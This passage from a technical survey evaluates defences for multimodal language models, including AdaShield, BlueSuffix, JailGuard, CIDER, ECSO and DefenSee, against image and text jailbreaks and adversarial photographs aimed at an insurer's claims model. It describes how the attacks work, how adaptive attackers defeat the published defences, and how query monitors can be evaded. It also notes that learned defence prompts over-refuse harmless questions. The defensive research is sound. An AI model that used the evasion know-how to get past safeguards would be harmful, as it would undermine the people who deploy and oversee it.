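A defender could spend less by accepting a weaker defence. Training with 20 random directions would take 600 million calls and cost about $350,000, but certified accuracy at radius 0.5 would fall by half. A smaller autoencoder looks like a better way to save money. Halving the compressed list to 96 numbers would halve the calls that the coordinate-wise method needs, and with exact gradients it lowered certified accuracy by only 1.4 points. Larger pictures require more calls. One epoch on the ImageNet subset takes 44 million, and 600 epochs would take 26.6 billion.

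### Why the method does not carry over to text replies

The calculation above assumes that each query returns a number that changes smoothly with the picture. A classifier that reports the probability of every class returns such numbers, and both ZO-AE-DS and the UNet method rely on them. A defender who receives only text has to count replies instead, as a query attacker would.

Detecting a rise from 10% to 11% in how often a reply appears takes 7,200 calls for each version of the picture. Measuring all 192 values would therefore take nearly 1.4 million calls and cost about $800, for one gradient on one training picture. This estimate is optimistic, because changing a single value by 0.005, the step used in the experiments, would probably change the frequency by much less than a percentage point.

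Free text has no fixed classes either, so it is unclear what the stability loss should compare. Restricting the model to a few damage grades would give the insurer classes but still no probabilities. The insurer could use another model to score how similar two replies are, but that score would jump whenever the wording changed.

The method does not strictly need classes. Zhang and colleagues also used it to protect a network that reconstructs images of handwritten digits from incomplete measurements. Under an attack of length 1, the average error was 0.164 with ZO-AE-DS and 0.346 without it. This network outputs a grid of continuous values, which gives the defender more information per query than a list of class probabilities, and far more than a text reply.

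Zeroth-order training needs fewer queries when the defender learns a prompt instead of an image network. In *ZIP*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used it to tune prompts for black-box vision-language models, aiming for accuracy on ordinary tasks rather than defence. They found that existing methods needed too many queries, so they reduced both the number of values to learn and the random error in the estimates. This improved query efficiency by 48% on average over the best alternative. A defender who writes prompts in ordinary words can avoid estimating gradients.

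### AdaShield: refining a defence prompt

*AdaShield* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) addresses jailbreaks that put the harmful request in the picture and keep the written question innocent. In one attack, FigStep, the picture shows a heading and an empty numbered list, and the text asks the model to fill in the list. In another, QR, the picture names an activity and the text asks for the steps to carry it out. Purifiers do little against either attack, as with other writing in pictures.

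The simpler version, AdaShield-S, puts one fixed prompt before every request. It tells the model to examine the image for harmful text or objects, consider the image and instruction together, reply "I am sorry" if the request is harmful, and otherwise carry it out. The wording affects both safety and general performance. When Wang and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5-13B to avoid harmful requests but did not specify the reply, QR succeeded 64.61% of the time, compared with 24.43% for the full prompt. When they left out the final instruction to carry out safe requests, CogVLM's score on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities, fell from 45.9 to 14.3.

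AdaShield-A learns a collection of defence prompts from the protected model's answers. For each malicious query in a small training set, it sends the query with the current defence prompt and searches the reply for phrases such as "I am sorry". If it finds none, it counts the defence as failed. A second language model, the defender, then uses the failed prompt and the harmful reply to write an improved prompt, and the test repeats. A prompt that works must also pass a check on a few other malicious queries. AdaShield-A then rewords it for variety and stores it with the query it was developed on.

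The number of calls depends on how many rounds each query needs. With 100 malicious queries, five rounds for each and 20 validation calls per round, the total would be 10,500 calls. At the rate assumed above, the images would cost about $6.

The wrapper uses CLIP to turn the text and image of each user request into vectors, then finds the most similar stored query. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the wrapper adds that query's defence prompt to the request. Otherwise it sends the request unchanged. Either way, it calls the model once per answer.

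| Model and defence | QR success rate | FigStep success rate | MM-Vet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, none | 75.75% | 70.47% | 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, fixed prompt | 24.43% | 26.05% | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, learned prompts | 15.22% | 10.47% | 36.3 |
| CogVLM, none | 83.62% | 85.19% | 50.0 |
| CogVLM, fixed prompt | 16.07% | 0% | 45.9 |
| CogVLM, learned prompts | 1.37% | 0% | 51.0 |
| MiniGPT-v2, none | 65.75% | 95.71% | 14.8 |
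| MiniGPT-v2, fixed prompt | 0% | 0% | 1.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2, learned prompts | 0% | 0% | 13.9 |

The success rates count any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. When a GPT model rechecked the replies, FigStep's success rate on LLaVA with learned prompts was 22.33% instead of 10.47%. On MiniGPT-v2, adding the fixed prompt to every query stopped every attack but also nearly all useful answers. Most of the recovery in useful answers comes from the similarity threshold, which lets the wrapper pass ordinary questions through without adding a prompt.

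Choosing the closest prompt matters less for stopping attacks. QR succeeded on LLaVA 18.20% of the time with a random prompt from the collection and 15.22% with the closest one.

Learning from the protected model's own answers helped. When Wang and colleagues gave LLaVA the prompts learned with CogVLM, QR succeeded 22.26% of the time and FigStep 25.43%, barely less often than with the fixed prompt. CogVLM gained more from LLaVA's prompts, which lowered QR's success to 7.33%, but its own prompts worked even better. A defender who builds the collection on a free open model might therefore lose much of the benefit.

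MM-Vet is an easy test for the threshold because its questions do not resemble the stored attacks. Harmless requests on a sensitive subject are more likely to trigger a learned prompt, and some of these prompts are blunt. One prompt for financial advice requires an answer that starts with "I am sorry" and refuses to make any suggestion. The refinement loop rewards refusals on malicious queries and never checks harmless ones, so nothing in it favours a more careful rule. An insurer whose customers ask about payouts would need to add harmless questions to the validation set.

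### Defence prompts against other attacks

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested AdaShield's fixed prompt on GPT-4o. The prompt reduced FigStep's success rate from 9.67% to 1.27%. It reduced the rate for HIMRD, which divides the harmful intent between text and image, from 12.87% to 1.40%, and the rate for CS-DJ, which distracts the model with several smaller pictures, from 23.00% to 9.07%. The prompt did worst against MML, which encodes the request so that the model has to decode it. MML's success rate fell only from 56.60% to 37.93%, perhaps because the prompt tells the model to examine the picture, and the picture contains nothing recognisably harmful.

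Prompt defences are also vulnerable to repeated attempts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested two of them on text models with 300 harmful requests. An attacker who was allowed ten attempts per request succeeded on 60.3% of requests against one defence and 56.7% against the other. Testing with a fixed set of prompts made the protection look about three times as large as it was against this attacker. The attacker's first attempt did about as well as the fixed prompts, and the increase in success came from later attempts. This suggests that limiting resubmissions would help any defence that depends on the model following an instruction, including AdaShield.

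One response is to keep training the defence while the system is in use. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a small language model that rewrites prompts for a text-only model and learns from rewards for the replies. The rewriter keeps updating throughout the evaluation, so the queries used to build the defence can no longer be counted separately from the calls made per answer. Estimating each reward takes several replies to the same prompt, so every update needs more queries.

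Some newer methods need more than query access. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) inserts learned vectors between the protected model's layers. It leaves the weights unchanged, but the insurer could not apply it to a commercial model.

### BlueSuffix: learning from a score of 0 or 1

*BlueSuffix* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines three components. DiffPure cleans the image. A language model, GPT-4o or the open Llama-3-8B, rewrites the user's text in more detail without changing its meaning. A small language model, GPT-2, then adds a short suffix that helps the protected model recognise a harmful request. Only GPT-2 learns from the protected model's replies.

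During training, the generator writes a suffix $s$ for the rewritten text $\hat T$. The system sends the cleaned image, the text and the suffix to the protected model, and GPT-4o judges the reply $y$. The reward $R(y)$ is 1 if the reply is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat T)}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\hat T)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid\hat T)\big).$$

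Here $\pi$ is the generator's probability for each suffix, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original GPT-2. The second term penalises the generator for moving far from ordinary GPT-2 text, which stops it from repeating a single successful suffix.

This needs no gradients from the protected model, because the gradient of the average reward with respect to the generator's parameters $\psi$ is

$$\nabla_\psi\,\mathbb{E}[R(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(s\mid\hat T)\big].$$

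The protected model affects training only through the reward, and the defender can compute everything else from GPT-2. In effect, training makes suffixes that earned a reward of 1 more likely. Zhao and colleagues use a standard refinement, proximal policy optimisation, which limits the size of each update. They train on difficult jailbreaks, which suits the method because a prompt doesn't show which suffixes are better if they all get the same score.

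Training took about 300 epochs, with one call to the protected model per prompt per epoch. For 1,000 training prompts, this would be 300,000 calls, or about $170 at the rate assumed above, plus the cost of 300,000 judgements. ZO-AE-DS on CIFAR-10 would need about 19,000 times as many calls. At run time, the wrapper calls the protected model and the rewriting model once each and runs DiffPure once.

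The main test used BAP, an attack that perturbs the image and rewrites the text. The table gives BAP's success rate. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, the attack images came from LLaVA.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02% | 62.26% | 40.98% |
| Fixed safety prompt | 28.36% | 21.42% | 2.22% |
| DiffPure and fixed safety prompt | 11.84% | 16.07% | 2.92% |
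| Image and text purifiers | 18.19% | 14.94% | 1.85% |
| Text purifier and suffix | 15.42% | 14.11% | 1.35% |
| BlueSuffix (all three components) | 4.65% | 9.37% | 0.47% |

Adding the learned suffix to the two purifiers lowered the attack success rate by 13.5 points on LLaVA and 5.6 on MiniGPT-4. The generator was trained only on LLaVA's replies, so the larger drop on LLaVA is consistent with AdaShield's transfer test. On Gemini, a fixed safety prompt already stopped nearly all the attacks, so a learned suffix could add little.

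The comparison doesn't include both purifiers with a fixed safety prompt. DiffPure with a fixed prompt did better on LLaVA than the two purifiers together, so part of the suffix's benefit may come simply from including a safety reminder.

Zhao and colleagues also argue that the suffix draws on both image and text. They report that including the suffix raised the mutual information between inputs and output, a measure of how much knowing one tells you about the other, from 4.37 to 4.47. But adding an input can never lower the true mutual information, so a small rise is weak evidence. The generator also does not receive the image, so it cannot fit the suffix to what the image shows.

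The defence also worked on new requests. The training prompts covered all 13 topics of the benchmark used in the main test, so Zhao and colleagues also tested it on RedTeam-2K, a separate set of requests. BAP's success rate there fell from 80.20% to 7.05% on LLaVA, from 82.20% to 14.90% on MiniGPT-4 and from 52.95% to 2.50% on Gemini. Four other attacks, two on images and two on text, had a success rate of zero on every model tested.

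BlueSuffix's adaptive test gives weaker support. The attacker ran BAP again on the prompts that BlueSuffix had cleaned, and the success rate on LLaVA rose only from 4.65% to 5.64%. BlueSuffix then also cleaned the new prompts, and, unlike stronger attacks on purifiers, the attack did not optimise the image through DiffPure.

To measure the loss on harmless requests, Zhao and colleagues gave LLaVA 500 ordinary text prompts, each with a harmless image. GPT-4o judged 81.6% of the undefended replies acceptable, compared with 78.0% for BlueSuffix, 78.8% for DiffPure alone and 74.8% for the fixed safety prompt. The learned suffix therefore seems to harm ordinary replies less than a fixed warning does. The prompts come from AlpacaEval, a test for text-only models, so most of the right answers do not depend on the image. The result therefore does not rule out the damage that DiffPure did to LLaVA's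 reading of text in pictures.

### Using the same training for wrong answers

AdaShield and BlueSuffix reward harmless replies, but the insurer needs correct ones. Both would give the full reward to a reply that describes a scratched car as a write-off, because the reply is harmless. The insurer could keep BlueSuffix's training loop but give a reward of 1 when the model's damage grade matches a human assessor's. With 1,000 photographs and 300 epochs, the images would cost about $1,550.

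The trained suffix might still work poorly. In many jailbreaks, the model can recognise the harmful request, and a reminder is enough to make it refuse. But an attacked photograph gives the language model the wrong visual features, and no suffix can restore the right ones. CoDefend's learned prefix often lowered accuracy on attacks its purifier had not been trained on, so the insurer should train on photographs altered by some attacks and test on photographs altered by others. Both sets should include clean photographs. Otherwise, if all the training attacks were designed to raise damage grades, a suffix that lowers every grade would score well.

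## Detecting attacks from inputs, answers and query patterns

A wrapper can also decide whether to trust a request instead of trying to repair it. It computes a score from the image, the text or the model's answers and compares it with a threshold. It can then send a suspicious request to a person, refuse it or handle it more cautiously. Photographs that pass can reach the model unaltered, with number plates and odometer readings intact. The main drawback is false alarms, which delay or block requests from honest customers.

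False alarms can outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims contain an attack, and a detector catches 80% of attacks but also flags 5% of honest claims. It will flag 80 attacks and 495 honest claims, so only about one in seven flagged claims will contain an attack.

### Comparing the answers to altered copies

Voting over altered copies works because attacks are often fragile. *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fragility to detect them. Its wrapper makes eight altered copies of a request, sends each to the protected model and measures how much the replies differ. It can flip, rotate, crop, blur or mask an image, or change its colours. The standard version mixes three alterations that worked well in earlier tests.

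The wrapper turns each reply into a vector and computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ between replies $i$ and $j$. Dividing each row of $S$ by its sum gives a list $Q_i$, which describes how similar reply $i$ is to every reply. The wrapper then compares these lists in pairs:

$$D_{ij} = \sum_{k} Q_i(k)\,\log\frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)}.$$

The wrapper flags the request if any $D_{ij}$ reaches the threshold, which is 0.025 for images on MiniGPT-4 and 0.02 for text on GPT-3.5. If all eight replies had a pairwise similarity of 0.95, the largest $D_{ij}$ would be about 0.0003. If one reply instead had a similarity of only 0.5 to the other seven, the largest $D_{ij}$ would be about 0.12, so a single odd reply is enough to flag the request. The wrapper also flags the request if all eight replies are refusals.

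On harmless inputs and 15 kinds of attack, JailGuard correctly classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs. It passed more than 80% of harmless inputs, so its false-alarm rate could be nearly 20%. At that rate, the insurer would flag almost 2,000 of its 9,900 honest claims.

A request that passes takes nine calls, eight for the copies and one for the original. At the Claude Opus 5.5 price, this costs about 4.7 cents for a 1000-by-1000-pixel photograph. Using four copies did not lower accuracy much. The right threshold depends on the model, so the insurer would have to set its own. Testing 1,000 honest photographs to do this would take 8,000 build-time queries and cost about $41.

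JailGuard also depends on the protected model's safety training. *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 800 pairs of adversarial images and harmful requests. JailGuard detected 32.25% of them with InstructBLIP, 39.50% with LLaVA-1.5, 69.50% with MiniGPT-4, 77.50% with Qwen-VL and 94.00% with GPT-4V. A model that readily answers harmful requests may give similar harmful replies to every copy, which leaves JailGuard no divergence to detect. The last result probably overstates JailGuard's contribution, because GPT-4V already resisted these attacks well and JailGuard counts eight refusals as a detection.

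The insurer would face the same problem with wrong answers. If the model still classifies an attacker's photograph as a crushed car after a flip or a blur, all eight replies will agree and the attack will pass. An attacker who knows about JailGuard can use EOT to aim for this. But a genuine photograph on the border between two damage grades may get mixed replies and set off a false alarm.

### Watching the image change under denoising

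CIDER, the detector that Xu and colleagues propose, makes no calls to the protected model during its check. It relies on the idea that an image optimised to get a harmful request answered takes on some of that request's meaning. In their tests, such images were almost always closer to the request than clean photographs were. The similarity alone does not separate the two groups, because it varies too much from one request to the next. CIDER therefore measures how far the similarity falls when a diffusion model denoises the image:

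$$\cos\big(\phi_T(T),\,\phi_I(I)\big) - \cos\big(\phi_T(T),\,\phi_I(I_k)\big) > \tau.$$

Here $I_k$ is the image after $k$ denoising steps, and $\phi_T$ and $\phi_I$ are the text and image encoders. CIDER runs 350 steps and checks the similarity every 50 steps. If any drop exceeds $\tau$, the wrapper refuses the request. Otherwise it sends the original image to the protected model in a single call. CIDER uses the encoders from LLaVA-1.5 whichever model it protects, so it is a black-box defence built on a surrogate.

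Xu and colleagues paired harmful requests with clean photographs and set the threshold $\tau$ so that 95% of these pairs passed. CIDER then detected 79.69% of 800 attacked pairs, and the attack success rate on LLaVA fell from 60% to zero. It also detected 93.87% of pairs from a second attack. The first test combined 160 requests with what must have been only five adversarial images, so it covers less variety than 800 unrelated pairs would.

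False alarms are a much bigger problem than the 95% figure implies. With CIDER on, scores on the MM-Vet test of general abilities fell by about 30%, which is more than refusing 5% of the questions could cause. One likely reason is that the harmful requests used to set the threshold were unrelated to the clean photographs. A harmless question is usually about something in the picture, so if denoising removes that detail, the similarity can fall even without an attack.

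Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, that CIDER lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 79.4% to 74.5% on VQAv2, but from 56.2% to 35.2% on VizWiz, a set of often blurred or badly framed photographs taken by blind people. If the refused questions were as hard as the rest, CIDER refused about 6% of the VQAv2 questions and 37% of the VizWiz questions. Customers' phone photographs may well resemble those in VizWiz, so the insurer should set the threshold using its own honest claims.

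Xu and colleagues also tried passing the denoised image to the model instead of refusing. This preserved most of the model's performance but lost much of the protection. They measured an added delay of 1.02 seconds per request, while Yeon and colleagues measured 8.5 seconds for their version, which uses Stable Diffusion.

CIDER's signal might also help detect insurance fraud, though the published tests cover only jailbreaks. The dishonest customer describes severe damage in his text and optimises the photograph to resemble it, so denoising the photograph could reduce the match between the two.

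### Checking the answer and hiding the image

ECSO, the method in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), checks the model's answer instead of the input. It relies on the safety training that the language model received before it could process images. A request goes through up to four steps:

1. The protected model answers the user's text and image as usual.
2. The wrapper shows the model the request and its answer and asks whether the answer is harmful.
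3. If the model says yes, the wrapper asks it to describe the image in light of the request.
4. The wrapper removes the image and asks the model to answer safely from the description.

ECSO makes two calls per request if the model judges its answer harmless and four if it does not. The model's judgment is a yes or no, so the defender has no numerical threshold to adjust. A false alarm adds two calls and produces an answer based on a caption, which is milder than a refusal. In tests by Yeon and colleagues, ECSO lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 2.9 points on VQAv2 and 5.0 points on VizWiz.

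The insurer would gain little from this method, because a wrong damage grade would pass the harm check. Even if the insurer changed the question, the model would write the description from the attacked photograph, so if it mistook a scratched car for a write-off, the description would probably repeat the mistake.

### Auditing the image and text together

*DefenSee* (Wang, Fok and Thing, 2025) turns the image into text before the protected model judges the request. One tool separates the regions that strongly activate a vision network from those that hardly do. Another cuts out the foreground, and BLIP-2 reads any writing. GPT-4o then describes the processed pictures. DefenSee combines the descriptions and any extracted writing with the user's text in one prompt, which tells the protected model to refuse if the request could lead to harmful content and otherwise to answer safely. Each answer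 takes one call to the protected model, plus the calls to GPT-4o.

To reduce false alarms, DefenSee first compares the request with stored examples, as AdaShield does. It uses CLIP vectors to compute two scores:

$$s_{\text{mal}} = \max_{m}\,\text{sim}(x, m), \qquad s_{\text{ben}} = 1 - \max_{b}\,\text{sim}(x, b).$$

Here $x$ is the request, $m$ ranges over known malicious examples and $b$ over harmless ones. The thresholds are 0.72 for $s_{\text{mal}}$ and 0.16 for $s_{\text{ben}}$. In the paper's main text, the audit runs if either score exceeds its threshold, but in an appendix both scores must do so. Only the main-text rule would trigger an audit of a new kind of attack that resembles none of the stored examples.

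Wang and colleagues tested DefenSee on MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests that rely on images or on text inside images. On MiniGPT-4, attacks succeeded 1.40% of the time with DefenSee, 8.11% with AdaShield's learned prompts, 43.04% with ECSO and about 47% with no defence. DefenSee wrongly refused 12% to 14% of harmless MM-Vet questions, while ECSO refused 3% to 4%. DefenSee took 6.68 seconds per request, compared with 5.15 for the undefended model and more than 15 for ECSO.

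These results probably favour DefenSee, because Wang and colleagues chose the thresholds on samples from the same two benchmarks. They also gave equal weight to the attack success rate and the false refusal rate. In the insurer's example, one missed attack raises the first rate by a percentage point, and 99 wrongly refused customers raise the second by the same amount. An insurer would have to decide whether one fraudulent payout is as bad as 99 wrong refusals.

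Removing any one of the three image analyses raised the attack success rate on one group of attacks from 1.79% to at most 2.26%. The analyses therefore overlap a good deal. The evaluation does not test the audit prompt on its own, so it is hard to tell how much the three analyses add together. It also leaves out pixel perturbations. If such an attack misled GPT-4o as well, the audit would work from a wrong description.

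### Comparative tests from 2026

Yeon and colleagues compared their detector, FlowGuard, with CIDER and ECSO. The table gives attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B for harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench.

| Attack | No defence | CIDER | ECSO | FlowGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompt with many fake examples | 58.4% | 53.9% | 57.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated rewording of the text | 53.4% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 11.8% |
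| Harmful writing in the image | 84.0% | 15.6% | 9.8% | 7.2% |
| Pixel changes within 16/255 | 51.0% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Pixel and text changes optimised together | 96.0% | 21.8% | 12.4% | 8.7% |

The pattern on Qwen2.5-VL was the same. CIDER and ECSO cut the success rate of the joint image and text attack from 97.5% to about 22% and 13% respectively, but text-only attacks still succeeded 46% to 58% of the time. CIDER predictably did badly on these, since denoising a clean image gives no information about the text. ECSO's failure is more surprising, because its check should catch a harmful answer whatever caused it.

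FlowGuard sends the protected model the text alone, the image with a neutral question, and the two together. It compares the probabilities of the first token in the three replies and flags combinations unlike those that ordinary questions produce. It wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs. Training on 2,000 harmless examples worked about as well as training on 5,000, so building the detector takes about 6,000 queries, three per example. FlowGuard requires token probabilities, which many newer commercial models don't return. On GPT-4.1 mini, whose interface returned the top few probabilities, it kept average attack success to 10.4%.

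Yeon and colleagues also attacked FlowGuard with an optimisation that penalised unusual probability patterns. Strengthening the penalty made the attack harder to detect but less successful. They tried only four settings, and the attack's success rate fell from 42.1% at one to 6.8% at the next. A setting between those two may offer the attacker a better compromise.

*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu et al., 2026) compared ECSO with ETA, a defence that uses CLIP to look for unsafe content in the image and adds a safety reminder to the prompt. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, both lowered the rate of unsafe replies on MM-SafetyBench from 40.46% to about 16%. ETA did much better against harmful writing in images, where the rate was 7.80%, compared with 37.40% for ECSO and 58.60% without a defence. Against adversarial images with no perturbation limit, the rate was 22.50% with ETA and 95.00% with ECSO. But ETA took two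 and a half hours on a test that the undefended model finished in 37 minutes.

The 95.00% is far higher than the 6.7% that Yeon and colleagues report for ECSO against pixel changes. Both attacks come from the same original method, but Yeon and colleagues limited the pixel changes in theirs to 16/255. A stronger adversarial image may also affect how the model judges its own answer if the wrapper leaves the image attached during the check. ECSO's results vary even on similar attacks. For MM-SafetyBench pictures that combine a scene with writing, Wang and colleagues measured 33.27% attack success on their LLaVA model with ECSO, about twice the rate in the GuardAlign comparison. Differences in model version, implementation and scoring could each explain part of that gap.

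JailGuard and ECSO need only the protected model's text replies. CIDER, DefenSee and (as the GuardAlign paper describes it) ETA also use other models, but the defender can run or rent these separately. Part of GuardAlign needs access to the protected model's internals, because it strengthens attention to a safety reminder in the middle layers. The other part uses CLIP to find and mask suspicious parts of the image. A wrapper could do this, but Zhu and colleagues report no result for masking alone.

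### Attacks that arrive without an image

A check on answers can fail against text attacks because it never runs. In *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested ECSO on five commercial models with harmful requests rewritten as programming tasks or logic problems. They sent each request once as text alone and once with an unrelated "decoy" image. The table gives attack success rates with ECSO on, from 100 requests per test.

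| Model | Programming, text only | Programming, with decoy | Logic, text only | Logic, with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 32% | 67% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 21% | 55% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 10% | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 4% | 62% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0% | 56% | 41% |

On text-only inputs, ECSO by itself made almost no difference. Programming attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 83% of the time with or without it. Adding the decoy to ECSO lowered that rate by 73 points, though the decoy had little effect without ECSO. Programming attacks on Claude rarely succeeded because the provider's filter returned empty replies to most of those requests.

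A blank white image worked about as well as the original decoy, so the image's content hardly matters. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, their version of ECSO returns the first answer unchecked when the request has no image. Adding any image turns on the harm check and the rewriting of the answer. They present this explanation as a hypothesis because they cannot inspect the providers' systems, but the way their own wrapper handles images is enough to explain most of the effect. The decoy also worked on three open models run without any provider's filter, although the drop on Qwen2.5-VL was only 7 to 13 points.

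A defence that depends on whether an image is present therefore lets the attacker choose whether it runs. The simplest remedy is to check every answer, whether or not the request includes an image. Adding a decoy to every text request is a poor substitute, because it raised the refusal rate for harmless requests from 3–22% to 20–79%, even without ECSO.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. In the worked example, the harm check and the final question both use the original request in plain words. A real defender would have only the disguised version, which might make the danger harder for the model to detect. Success rates for the same replies also differed by a factor of two to four depending on the judge model, although the decoy helped under every judge.

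Zhang and colleagues added the decoy only when GPT-4.1 mini classified the text as disguised. GPT-4.1 mini detected nearly all the programming attacks but only 12% to 16% of the logic attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, this method lowered the success rate of programming attacks from 89% to 10%, but that of logic attacks only from 49% to 42%. The refusal rate for harmless requests stayed at 11%.

An attacker can also supply the image. When Zhang and colleagues used an image containing an instruction to comply, the success rate of programming attacks on GPT-4o mini rose from 6% to 24%, still below the 78% without a defence. They tested only 50 requests on one model, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

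### Monitoring across requests

A query attack sends many nearly identical images, so the defender can look for it by storing a fingerprint of each upload and checking for clusters. A fingerprint is a short code that hardly changes when the picture changes slightly. A simple version divides the picture into an 8-by-8 grid and records whether each square is brighter than average, which gives 64 bits. Small changes to separate pixels largely cancel out within a square, so most of the bits stay the same. The wrapper could count two uploads as a match if their codes differ in at most ten bits.

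Suppose the insurer receives 1,000 photographs a day and keeps the last 50,000 fingerprints. It finds that two unrelated photographs match by chance once in 100,000 pairs. A new honest photograph will then have 0.5 chance matches on average. If the matches are independent, the probability of at least $m$ of them is

$$P(\text{at least } m) = 1 - e^{-0.5}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{0.5^k}{k!}.$$

For one match this is 39%, so flagging every match would cause about 390 false alarms a day. For five matches it is 0.017%, or about one false alarm every six days. With a threshold of five matches, the wrapper would still flag a query attacker on the sixth of his 20,000 images.

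The real false-alarm rate would be higher because the matches are not independent. Honest customers often photograph the same car several times from nearly the same place. The insurer could allow a few similar pictures within a claim and be stricter about matches across claims. It should also limit resubmissions separately, since a threshold of five matches gives a customer five chances to get past a wrapper that behaves randomly.

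Researchers have tested such monitors on image classifiers, and adaptive query attacks have evaded some of them. The dishonest customer can avoid the insurer's monitor more easily by practising his attack through his own account with the provider.

Monitoring cannot catch a transfer attack that arrives in a single request. The customer has optimised the photograph on open models, so the insurer has no earlier version to compare it with, and lowering the threshold would only add false alarms.

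## How far the published tests can be trusted

Most of the success rates given so far come from researchers testing their own defences. The results depend on whether the attacker knew of the defence, how strong the attack was and how the researchers scored the replies. Later tests by others, including attack designers, have often found much less protection.

### Attackers who know of the defence

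In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, was reported to have an attack success rate of 2%, but the adapted attack reached 96%. One of the most resistant defences, a detector called PIGuard, still missed 71% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With PIGuard on, the model completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without it.

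When the automated search for prompt injections succeeded, it took a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and the defence. The success rate also depended on both. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded on 75% of tasks without a defence and on 47% to 81% with one, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures.

All 12 defences protect models against text attacks, whereas the insurer wants to prevent wrong answers about photographs. The results apply most directly to the text side of a wrapper, because AdaShield's prompts and BlueSuffix's suffixes closely resemble the prompt defences that failed. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on images more reliable than their own automated attacks on text, so an attacker with the model's weights should find images easier to attack. But the dishonest customer doesn't have the weights, and he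 gets less feedback than Nasr and colleagues did. Their search against detectors used the detector's confidence score, while he learns only what happened to his claim.

Researchers have also found the gap between fixed and adapted attacks with images, most clearly when they attacked DiffPure with better gradients. Of the wrappers described above, CoDefend and SmoothGuard have not been tested against adapted attacks, and PDA was tested only against a weak one. Their published results are best read as upper limits on the protection they give.

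### Keeping the wrapper secret

An attack can succeed against a wrapper that the customer knows nothing about, as tests of MELON, one of the 12 defences, show. MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a hidden dummy task. If the model takes the same action again, the instruction must have come from the material it read, and MELON raises an alarm. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its paper and code. Secrecy therefore had a real benefit, but a small one considering that MELON was built around a secret.

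Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who did not know whether a challenge included a defence. They compared the participants with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

An attacker can also learn about a wrapper from its replies. Models often reveal parts of a safety prompt by repeating its phrases. A long delay suggests several calls per answer. Different answers to the same photograph suggest random treatment, although a commercial model's own randomness has the same effect. The insurer can remove most of these clues by sending the customer only the decision, without the model's text, and always after the same delay.

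A customer who sees only which of four damage grades the model chose still learns up to two bits from each reply, so three replies could in principle distinguish 64 wrappers. In practice he would need more because the replies are noisy, and each one requires a claim in his own name. But few wrappers have been published, and he can prepare photographs offline that work against some and fail against others.

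He may not need to identify the wrapper at all, since strong transfer attacks often survive preprocessing that the attacker did not plan for.

Kerckhoffs's rule suggests relying on secrets that can be replaced. If the insurer computes each photograph's random shift from a secret key, it can replace the key the day after a leak, whereas protection that depends on nobody knowing about the shifts would be permanently lost. However, an attacker who uses EOT to optimise over all the possible shifts doesn't need the key. The insurer should keep the details private, since this takes little effort, but test its wrapper against an attacker who knows everything except the key.

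### What attack papers find when they test defences

People who design attacks also test them against defences, and they have an interest in showing that the attacks survive. Three papers from 2026 report such tests, using transfer attacks at a budget of 16/255.

Jia and colleagues tested six preprocessing steps on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 100 image pairs per model. Two of the steps, ComDefend and DISCO, are trained networks. ComDefend compresses and rebuilds an image, and DISCO predicts each pixel's clean colours from the surrounding area. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested eight settings of simpler steps on GPT-4o and GPT-5, with 50 images.

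In *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that first matches a coarse version of the target picture and then adds detail in stages. They attacked six commercial models but tested defences only on four open ones: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, MiniCPM-o 4.5, LLaVA-1.6-13B and InternVL3.5-14B. The table gives the attack's remaining success rate after each defence step.

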